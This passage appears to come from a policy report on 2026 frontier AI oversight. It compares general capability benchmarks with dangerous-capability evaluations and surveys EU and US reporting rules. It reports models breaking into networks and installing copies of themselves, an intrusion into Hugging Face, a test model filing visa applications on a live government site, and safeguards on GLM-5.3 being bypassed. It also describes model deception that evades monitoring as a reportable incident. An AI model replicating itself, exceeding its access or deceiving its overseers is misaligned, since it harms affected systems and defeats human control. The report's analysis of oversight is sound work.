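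## Model releases compared on both measures

A general score costs much less to obtain than most threat-model evaluations, so it matters how well it predicts dangerous abilities. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence on this in *Safetywashing*, although they were investigating a different question. They suspected that many supposed safety benchmarks largely measured general ability. If so, a developer could claim to have made a model safer when it had only made it more capable. To test this, they needed a general ability score to compare with the safety benchmark scores.

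### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of many language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They standardised each test by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. A model's general score is then a weighted sum:

general score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

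Here z₁ to zₖ are the model's standardised scores on the k tests. Principal component analysis chooses the weights so that the weighted sum varies as much as possible between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Tests whose scores rise and fall together get large weights, and a test unrelated to the others gets a small one.

They then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with this score. A correlation, r, is 1 when two measures rise together perfectly and 0 when they have no such relationship. One benchmark, WMDP, uses more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models with higher general scores answered more of these questions correctly, and the correlation was strong.

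This result supports using general benchmarks as a trigger, but it probably overstates how well they work. WMDP and several of the tests behind the general score are exams, so some of the agreement may come from the shared format. The laboratory trial with Claude Opus 4 and other models suggests that results on such exams don't reliably predict performance in practical work.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) later found a second dimension in benchmark scores, after general ability. It named this dimension after the Claude models, which were relatively good at long tasks with software tools but relatively weak at mathematics and at tests with images. With four dimensions, the scores separate into abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question sets. WMDP's biology and chemistry questions then fall under scientific knowledge,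 and SWE-Bench Pro under long practical tasks. The four-way split is tentative because most models have scores on only a few of the tests.

If it is right, a single index mixes abilities that matter for different dangers. A general index could rise by the same amount whether a model gained scientific knowledge, which is relevant to questions about viruses, or got better at long tasks, which is relevant to breaking into a network. Epoch AI also warns that its index may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field, so a model built for hacking might not set off a general trigger.

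### Six releases on one index

The table below uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The gains come from figures that Epoch AI published in May 2026, and a dash marks a missing value.

| Release | ECI gain over predecessor | Main threat-model result | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.3 (over Claude Sonnet 3.7) | Novices' weapons plans scored 2.5 times as high as without AI | Anthropic could not rule out its biological threshold and applied stricter safeguards |
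| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.4 (over Opus 4.5) | Success at breaking in and installing a working model rose from 16% to 81% | Palisade Research published the result three months after release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | First to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts | Anthropic announced the hacking ability and restricted access |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 (over GPT-5.4) | Second to complete The Last Ones | AISI put it at a similar level to Mythos Preview |
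| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | No success on Zero Energy | OpenAI rated it High for hacking |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs on Zero Energy | OpenAI could not rule out Critical, then confirmed it 25 days later |

Sol and Astra came out after May. Anthropic's own index can't supply the missing value for Mythos Preview because the index uses a different scale. Missing values are a practical weakness of a trigger based on general benchmarks, since outsiders may struggle to collect enough results for a model that few people can use.

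Opus 4 had the smallest measured gain, but its release led Anthropic to adopt stricter safeguards. It came out three months after Sonnet 3.7 and scored only 1.3 points higher, a slower rise than the roughly one point a month between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The gain is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's interval runs from 140.4 to 150.4 for Opus 4 and from 139.5 to 148.5 for Sonnet 3.7. Some of the error probably affects both models equally and cancels out in the comparison, but a regulator still couldn't have been confident from these scores that Opus 4 was better.

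When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task a model could do, as METR measures it. A rule requiring developers to report any release that gained at least 5 points would have applied to only one of the three releases with known gains, Opus 4.6. It would have missed Opus 4 and GPT-5.5, which matched an early version of Mythos Preview.

The rule would also be easy to avoid, even by accident. OpenAI's models gained 8.2 points in total from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5:

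| Release | ECI | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.7 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.1 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.2 | +2.1 |

No release gained 5 points over the one before it, so OpenAI would never have had to report. GPT-5.3 Codex, which was 5.9 points above GPT-5, would have triggered a rule that measured the gain since the last reported model. Any trigger based on improvement should therefore measure gains from the last disclosure instead of the last release.

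Opus 4.6 looks like a success for the general measure, since a large gain on the index coincided with a large gain in a dangerous ability. The other models in Palisade's replication test make this less convincing. The success rates below leave out refusals:

| Model | ECI | Success in Palisade's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.4 | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.7 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 16% |
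| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.3 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.1 | 33% |

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the index rose by 6.5 points and the success rate by 10. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the index rose by 5.4 points and the success rate by 65. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on the index but succeeded less than half as often.

The two columns correlate at about 0.68, so general ability accounts for a little under half of the variation, but six models are far too few to estimate this figure precisely. Still, the pattern fits Epoch AI's finding about Claude models, because Palisade's test is a long practical task and the Claude model did better than the GPT models at each level of general ability.

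### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Sol and Astra can be compared more directly because the same developer made both, and one never succeeded on Zero Energy while the other succeeded consistently.

The general gain was much smaller. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, combines ten tests into its Intelligence Index. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports the company's finding that Astra performed about as well as Sol on this index while using fewer tokens. Astra improved significantly on a separate programming index. A regulator looking only at the Intelligence Index would have seen a more efficient model about as capable as its predecessor.

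The size of the gain depends on the version of the index. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1, then one of the strongest public models, which suggests a larger improvement over Sol. Raschka (2026) points out in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the index's tests change between versions. The two findings may therefore come from different sets of tests.

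Individual benchmarks also moved by very different amounts. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for Sol, and Astra took about half the time. On a knowledge test, how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance fell from 92% to 51%. Depending on the benchmark chosen, the results could support describing Astra as either a small step or a large one.

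The choice of tests explains part of the mismatch. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* lists the ten tests in version 4.3, which include programming, science and general knowledge. None is designed around breaking into a defended network.

The way the tests count success explains another part. Suppose an attack needs 50 steps in a row, and a model gets each step right 93% of the time. It completes the attack in 0.93^50, or about 3%, of attempts. If it gets each step right 99.5% of the time, it completes the attack in 78% of attempts. A benchmark that scored single steps would show a gain of 6.5 points, slightly less than Astra's gain on OSWorld, while on the range the model would go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Real attacks allow retries and alternative routes, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

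The cyber result can also mislead. If one model always fails a cyber range and the next always succeeds, the result shows that the second model has passed a certain level, but not by how much. Sol might have been just short of succeeding.

### Why a high correlation can predict badly

The index seems to be a much better predictor across many models over several years. Its correlation with METR's time horizons is about 0.92. Even a correlation that high can be of little use for predicting the next release.

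Suppose that general ability and a dangerous ability have a correlation of 0.9, and measure both in standard deviations. The best straight-line prediction is

dangerous ability = 0.9 × general ability

and the typical size of the error is

√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44

Even with a correlation of 0.9, a model's dangerous ability is often 0.44 standard deviations above or below the level predicted from its general score.

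That error is large compared with the difference between two successive models, though small compared with the differences among all models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.8 on the ECI and GPT-5.5 scores 158.2. If models were spread evenly between those scores, the standard deviation would be about 10.5 points. GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4 is then only 0.2 of a standard deviation, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.18 in the dangerous ability. The gain would have to be about 5 points, more than twice as large, to move the prediction by as much as the typical error.

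Predicting the change between two models is less accurate than predicting one model's result, because both predictions have errors. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the predicted change is √2 × 0.44, or about 0.62. If they also follow a bell curve, a predicted rise of 0.18 leaves a 39% chance that the dangerous ability falls and a 9% chance that it rises by more than one standard deviation, over five times the predicted rise. Disclosure rules are meant to catch rises that large, but the general score would not reveal one.

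The errors may not be independent, since successive models from one developer often share strengths and weaknesses. If the errors' correlation were 0.5, the typical error in the change would fall back to 0.44, which is still more than twice the predicted rise. A regulator could reduce this error further by recording how far each developer's earlier models were from the prediction, provided the developer's methods didn't change much between releases.

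Looking only at the leading models also lowers the correlation itself. If the relationship and the typical error stay the same but the models are more alike, the new correlation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the standard deviation of general ability in the smaller group divided by that in the full group. In Epoch AI's May figures, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark all score between 155 and 158, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. That makes u about 0.11, and a correlation of 0.9 across all models falls to about 0.2 among these six. Height and weight behave similarly. They correlate well among people of all ages, but height is a poor guide to which of several adults of nearly the same height is heaviest.

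This argument applies to single releases. Over longer periods, the general score predicts dangerous ability much better. A gain of 20 points is nearly two standard deviations, so the predicted rise in dangerous ability is about 1.7, far larger than the error. A regulator could reasonably conclude from such a gain that models had become more dangerous overall and that older threat-model tests needed replacing, but a 2-point gain wouldn't be reliable evidence that the latest model was safe to leave untested.

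All these calculations assume a straight-line relationship. Zero Energy suggests that some dangerous abilities stay near zero and then rise steeply. If so, the errors would be largest when a model is about to cross a threshold.

### The lag of open-weight models

Another way to compare the two measures is by the lag of open-weight models, which is the time between a closed model reaching a certain score and an open-weight model matching it.

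In late 2026, open-weight models lagged closed models by about three months on general ability. For each open-weight release, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that model's score 93 days earlier.

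In cybersecurity, the lag between open-weight and closed models was about twice as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's separate cyber index in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Closed models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier.

These two figures differ in date, leading model, index and method. Raschka counts only closed models that were available to the public, whereas Epoch AI's cyber index has included Mythos Preview, which was not. Raschka's figure also grows every day until a better open-weight model appears, and it was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

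Other measurements show a smaller difference. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months on its general index in May. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months on hacking tests in July. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges.

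| Measurement in 2026 | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | General | 3 months |
| AISI, December | Hacking | About 5 months |

The last row shows the 148 days between the launch of Mythos 5 on 9 June and the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. It is the most useful row to compare with Raschka's, because both cover the same open-weight model on the same day, when its general lag was 64 days. The 148 days could be too low, since an earlier closed model might have done equally well on the new ranges. On this evidence, Kimi K3.1 Pro was considerably further behind in hacking than in general ability.

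General scores may make open-weight models look closer to the leading models than they are. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models train them more aggressively for benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The difference between those lags is about as large as the difference between the lags in general ability and hacking in late 2026, so familiarity with the tests may explain some of the second difference.

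The general lag also depends on which ability is measured. In September, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, a skill unrelated to hacking. Long lags therefore also occur in harmless abilities, and a single general figure hides large differences among those abilities.

For hacking in late 2026, a regulator that relied on the general lag would have underestimated how much time defenders had. That is the safer mistake, but there is no reason to expect the general lag to err in that direction for every danger. An open-weight model trained mainly on biology could be close behind the leading models in that field even if its general score was far lower. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reports general and threat-specific results separately, which allows this sort of comparison. It judged that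 GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

A model can be dangerous even if it is months behind the leading models. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits affecting six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but anyone can download the model and check their findings.

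Their account also suggests what defenders can do during the lag. The organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software between its announcement in April and the end of September.

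## Reporting duties in European and American rules

Most reporting duties in European and American law apply when a developer has used a certain amount of computing power in training, when it is releasing a model, or when a model has caused serious harm. They don't depend on general benchmarks or threat-model evaluations. Regulators can check these conditions more easily than a model's capabilities, but the conditions don't directly show what a model can do.

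The table lists the main reporting duties as of December 2026. The New York and Illinois duties had not yet taken effect, and Congress had not enacted either federal proposal.

| Rule | What sets off the duty | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Computing power (more than 10^25 training operations) or very high general capability | European Commission | Two weeks after the developer meets the condition or learns that it will |
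| EU Code of Practice | Release | EU AI Office | At release |
| EU AI Act and Code | Serious incident | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, New York and Illinois | Release of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The public | At or before release |
| California, New York and Illinois | Assessment of risk from internal use | A state agency | Normally every 3 months |
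| California | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York | Critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | Emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours |
| Federal review framework | Planned release of a "covered frontier model" | Federal government | Up to 30 days before other partners get access |
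| White House demand of October 2026 | Incident | Federal officials | Immediately |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The article mentions benchmarks as a way to assess this, but doesn't specify a test or score. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets this standard.

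A developer can estimate that number in advance:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to learn from it. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American states' threshold of 10^26. Developers choose the number of weights and tokens before training starts, so they know early whether a model will exceed a threshold. Article 52 then gives them two weeks to notify the Commission, which could hear about a model months before its release. At that stage, even the developer has little evidence of what the model will be able to do.

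A developer can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model, despite the computing power used to train it, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, types of input and output, autonomy, access to tools, number of users, and results on benchmarks and other capability evaluations. General benchmarks therefore have a formal role, but no particular score obliges the Commission to act, so someone first has to notice that a model below the threshold is unusually capable.

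The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In November 2025 it proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly concerned other parts of the Act, such as the timetable for high-risk uses.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail of the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. The Code is much closer to a threat-model approach. Signatories must assess four dangers: cyber-offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also define levels of risk for each, largely in terms of capabilities. By the time a model reaches the market, they must give the AI Office a report on its tests and safeguards.

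The Code also uses the term "trigger points" for moments during a model's life when the developer runs quick, often automated, evaluations. These points might depend on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or access to new tools. Reaching one obliges the developer to test the model, but not to tell anyone the result.

A provision more useful for advance warning requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached, and to include the estimate in the safety framework they share with the AI Office. Like Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research, this provision relies on the developer's own forecast.

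The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches (including theft of a model's weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, says OpenAI notified EU authorities after its models broke into Hugging Face. But the brief criticises the European rules because they don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

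### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 was the model for the New York and Illinois laws. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

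In December 2026 only California's law was in force. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed that state's law on 6 July. Most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, its requirements for safety frameworks and independent audits start in 2028.

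All three laws require a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer has to state basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Only large developers have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A small developer could therefore release an exceptionally dangerous model without publishing any results about the danger.

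Under the release duty, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use. A limited launch to selected customers therefore counts, but giving outsiders the model mainly for evaluation doesn't. Project Glasswing would probably have counted as deployment, because the partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to secure their own software.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework that sets capability thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers choose the thresholds, and crossing one doesn't by itself require a notice, but they must comply with their own frameworks. If a company promised to notify the state within five days of crossing a threshold, failing to do so would break the law. This strengthens voluntary promises but also gives companies a reason to promise less. They can change their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and a justification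 within 30 days.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

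The three states differ most over timing. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe one has. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the reporting period also begins at reasonable belief, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

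Large developers also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. In California, a developer can set another "reasonable" schedule by informing the agency in writing, while in New York the developer needs the agency's agreement.

The public learns much less, and much later. All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use assessments from their public records laws. Instead, the agencies will publish anonymised annual reports on incidents, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These reports may help lawmakers revise the rules, but they will come too late for a software maintainer who needs to fix a flaw.

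### Dangerous results in unreleased models

Suppose a developer discovers in testing that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks without human help. None of the three state laws requires a prompt report of that result alone. They define a critical safety incident as one of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
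- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Only the deception condition can apply before anyone is harmed, and it concerns what a model has done rather than its capabilities.

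Under these definitions, autonomous replication is not reportable by itself. If a model copied its own weights to a computer outside the company and nobody was injured, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also used deception that met the last condition. The EU Code, by contrast, requires developers to report a serious breach of this kind within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

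A regulator is most likely to learn of a dangerous result before release through the quarterly summaries that the states require, but these cover only risks from internal use. They would clearly include an assessment of whether staff could lose control of a model. They might not include a finding that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, because that danger would come mainly from giving the public access. The state might first see such a result in the report published at release.

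A developer can wait until its next summary to report even a result that belongs there. Suppose a developer had filed a summary on 5 August 2026 and the next day came to the same conclusion OpenAI reached about GPT-6 Astra, that it could not rule out Critical capability. Its next summary would have been due on 5 November, 63 days after OpenAI released Astra. The laws mention written updates "as appropriate" but set no deadline for them.

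European law has a similar gap. The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, although the Commission expects developers to notify it earlier about the models that use the most compute. The Code sets no separate deadline for reporting a dangerous result before release. OpenAI's early warning about Astra was therefore voluntary under both European and American rules.

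### The federal review

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as an attempt to oversee the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. Under its voluntary framework, as summarised in the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, developers could have their models benchmarked and give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, which is longer than a product cycle, according to the post.

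Counting from the release to partners is sensible, because a rule that counted back from a general launch might have produced no notice of Claude Mythos Preview.

The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who could see it. The order's focus on hacking and its provision for benchmarking suggest that results on cyber tests may decide which models count as "covered". If so, this would be the only duty in the table that depends on the result of a test for a specific danger.

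Keeping such a criterion secret makes it harder for developers to tune a model to stay just below it. But it also prevents outsiders from checking how often the framework misses a dangerous model or delays a harmless one. A developer that has not seen the criterion may not know whether its next model is covered.

The Center for American Progress and the LessWrong post both argue that the framework is voluntary in name only. By 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a proposed system of mandatory pre-release approval as a way to formalise what the administration was already doing. Federal intervention also went beyond pre-release reviews. The Brennan Center reports that in June the government banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5.

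In October, the White House added incidents as a trigger for disclosure, after Anthropic reported that a model under test, unable to load a practice form, had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, then told developers to report any incident caused by one of their models immediately, and to put right any damage without delay. It put a senior defence official in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

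"Immediately" is stricter than any state deadline, but it is hard to apply without a definition of an incident. The visa applications prompted the federal demand, but they caused no known harm and so would not have met the states' definition. In early December, the Super Intelligence Force also gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Proposals in Congress

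PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill introduced on 25 June that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. It would come closest to filling the gap in the state laws, because the capability itself would trigger a report. Its effect would depend on how it defined "dangerous" and how soon after a test developers had to report.

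The three most prominent proposals in December were the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, none of which had become law. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main trigger |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In the July version, the developer's size determines its duties, and serious safety incidents require reports |
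| MONITOR Act | An advanced model needs government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Advanced models undergo evaluation, and the government can block those it finds dangerous |

The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original was meant to avoid a patchwork of state regulations by setting uniform national standards. Hashim and colleagues note that neither the revised version nor the other two proposals would override stronger state laws. If one of them passed, developers might have to report the same event to several authorities under different definitions. The state laws reduce this problem for incidents by letting their agencies accept compliance with equivalent or stricter federal reporting rules.

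Passage is uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### The case for triggers that are easy to check

The criteria in California's law for revising its definition of a frontier model are a good argument for computing-power thresholds. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple it is to decide who is covered, and whether outsiders can verify that decision. Computing power does well on all three, while a capability test can't be run until a model exists. Heim and Koessler preferred training compute as a first filter for much the same reasons.

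Release and incident triggers are also relatively easy to verify. All three states let the public report critical safety incidents, so the agency doesn't depend entirely on the developer to learn about them.

Verifiable triggers also leave room for the science of testing to improve. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma": lawmakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, but waiting may expose society to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check. Computing power and revenue determine which companies must produce that evidence, and the companies' own capability thresholds largely determine what it contains.

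AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that named SWE-bench Verified in 2025, for example, would have needed rewriting within months. But a requirement to publish the results of whatever tests a developer relies on can still apply after every benchmark has been replaced.

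This approach works only if somebody checks the evidence. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also think the state will have to respond to the prospect of AI fully automating AI research, which release reports and injury-based incident reports are not well suited to detect. They disclose that one member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI, but their recommendations would increase scrutiny of both companies.

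### What these triggers miss

A fixed amount of computing power corresponds to more and more ability over time. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that the efficiency of training methods often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, the computing power needed to match a model that originally took 10^26 operations is

operations after t months = 10^26 × 2^(−t/16)

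Between the enactment of SB 53 in September 2025 and December 2026, the computing power needed to match a model at the law's threshold of 10^26 operations would have fallen to about 5.5 × 10^25. About four and a half years after enactment, it would be 10^25, so a developer could build an equally capable model with a tenth of the threshold amount. The threshold would also still cover older, less efficient models that nobody considered advanced any longer.

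The more immediate problem is that some dangerous abilities don't need a very large model. In Palisade Research's replication demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of three machines. If it uses all of its roughly 27 billion weights, then by the earlier formula it would reach the EU threshold only after training on about 62 trillion tokens, and the American one after about 620 trillion, so the state laws are very unlikely to cover it. On safeguards, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's models at the time fell below California's threshold, even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

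A lower threshold would cover more of these models, but also many harmless ones. Neither the European nor the American thresholds measure how much computation a model uses on a task, although that amount made a large difference in AISI's cyber tests.

A release trigger, by contrast, covers the models people can use, but the notice may arrive on the day they start using them. The trigger also leaves out the internal models that provided some of the strongest evidence of faster progress at Anthropic. After a launch, a developer must report again if it substantially modifies the model, but under SB 53 the developer's own framework describes how it decides which changes are substantial. A better harness built by outsiders would not count as a modification by the developer.

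In an early test of California's incident triggers, GovAI reports, state officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the mandatory reporting threshold, because under SB 53 even a serious intrusion usually has to lead to injury or enormous damage. A rule that requires reports only after such harm provides little evidence about how often models misbehave. If one break-in in 100 caused reportable harm, there would be a 61% chance that 50 break-ins would produce no mandatory reports.

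GovAI therefore recommends requiring developers to report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Reporting near misses would give agencies much more information, but they would have to sort through many more reports. Singer and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, how to do that sorting.

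Incident rules also depend on having a developer to hold responsible. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, and adapt its strategy as it spread. California encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving models below the 10^26 threshold, and a developer may never learn how someone used a downloaded copy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California and New York impose duties only on model developers, whereas an earlier California bill that never became law would also have covered companies that supply computing power.

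California may change its approach. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from November to expand incident reporting and require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit AI systems that design their own successors. Independent testing during training could reveal a dangerous ability well before release, but the legislature would still have to decide which results testers must report and how quickly.

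## Proposals that combine both measures

Running full threat-model evaluations on every model throughout its training would be slow and expensive, and most of the effort would go into harmless models. Several proposals therefore use two stages. Scores on general benchmarks, which are cheap to run, determine which models get threat-model evaluations, and the results of those evaluations determine what the developer discloses.

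The Frontier Model Forum estimates that developers can compare a new model with an old one on automated benchmarks within days, and that testing whether a model removes a particular bottleneck takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings are worrying. Simulating a whole threat takes so many resources that the Forum suggests doing it periodically, rather than for every release, to measure the risk from current models in general.

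Heim and Koessler prefer training compute as the first filter. It is available earlier than a general score, but it is less informative because it doesn't measure what the model can do.

### Magic's policy and METR's template

The coding company Magic adopted a two-stage design in 2024. Its trigger was a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a general benchmark made from programming contest problems. Magic promised that if a model scored higher than this at the end of training, the company would adopt a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards before developing its models much further or releasing them. A small company could therefore put off the expense of dangerous-capability tests until its models were good enough to need them.

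Magic set this trigger close to the best scores of the time. According to METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are well behind the leaders, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8% on contest problems from April and May 2024. Magic would have had to catch up with the leading models before reaching its trigger. That is reasonable if a weaker model adds little to existing dangers, but it leaves no margin for the time needed to build the tests. LiveCodeBench adds new problems over time, so testers can leave out any that a model might have seen in training. But 50% may be harder to reach on problems from one period than from another, so the developer has to specify the period as well as the score.

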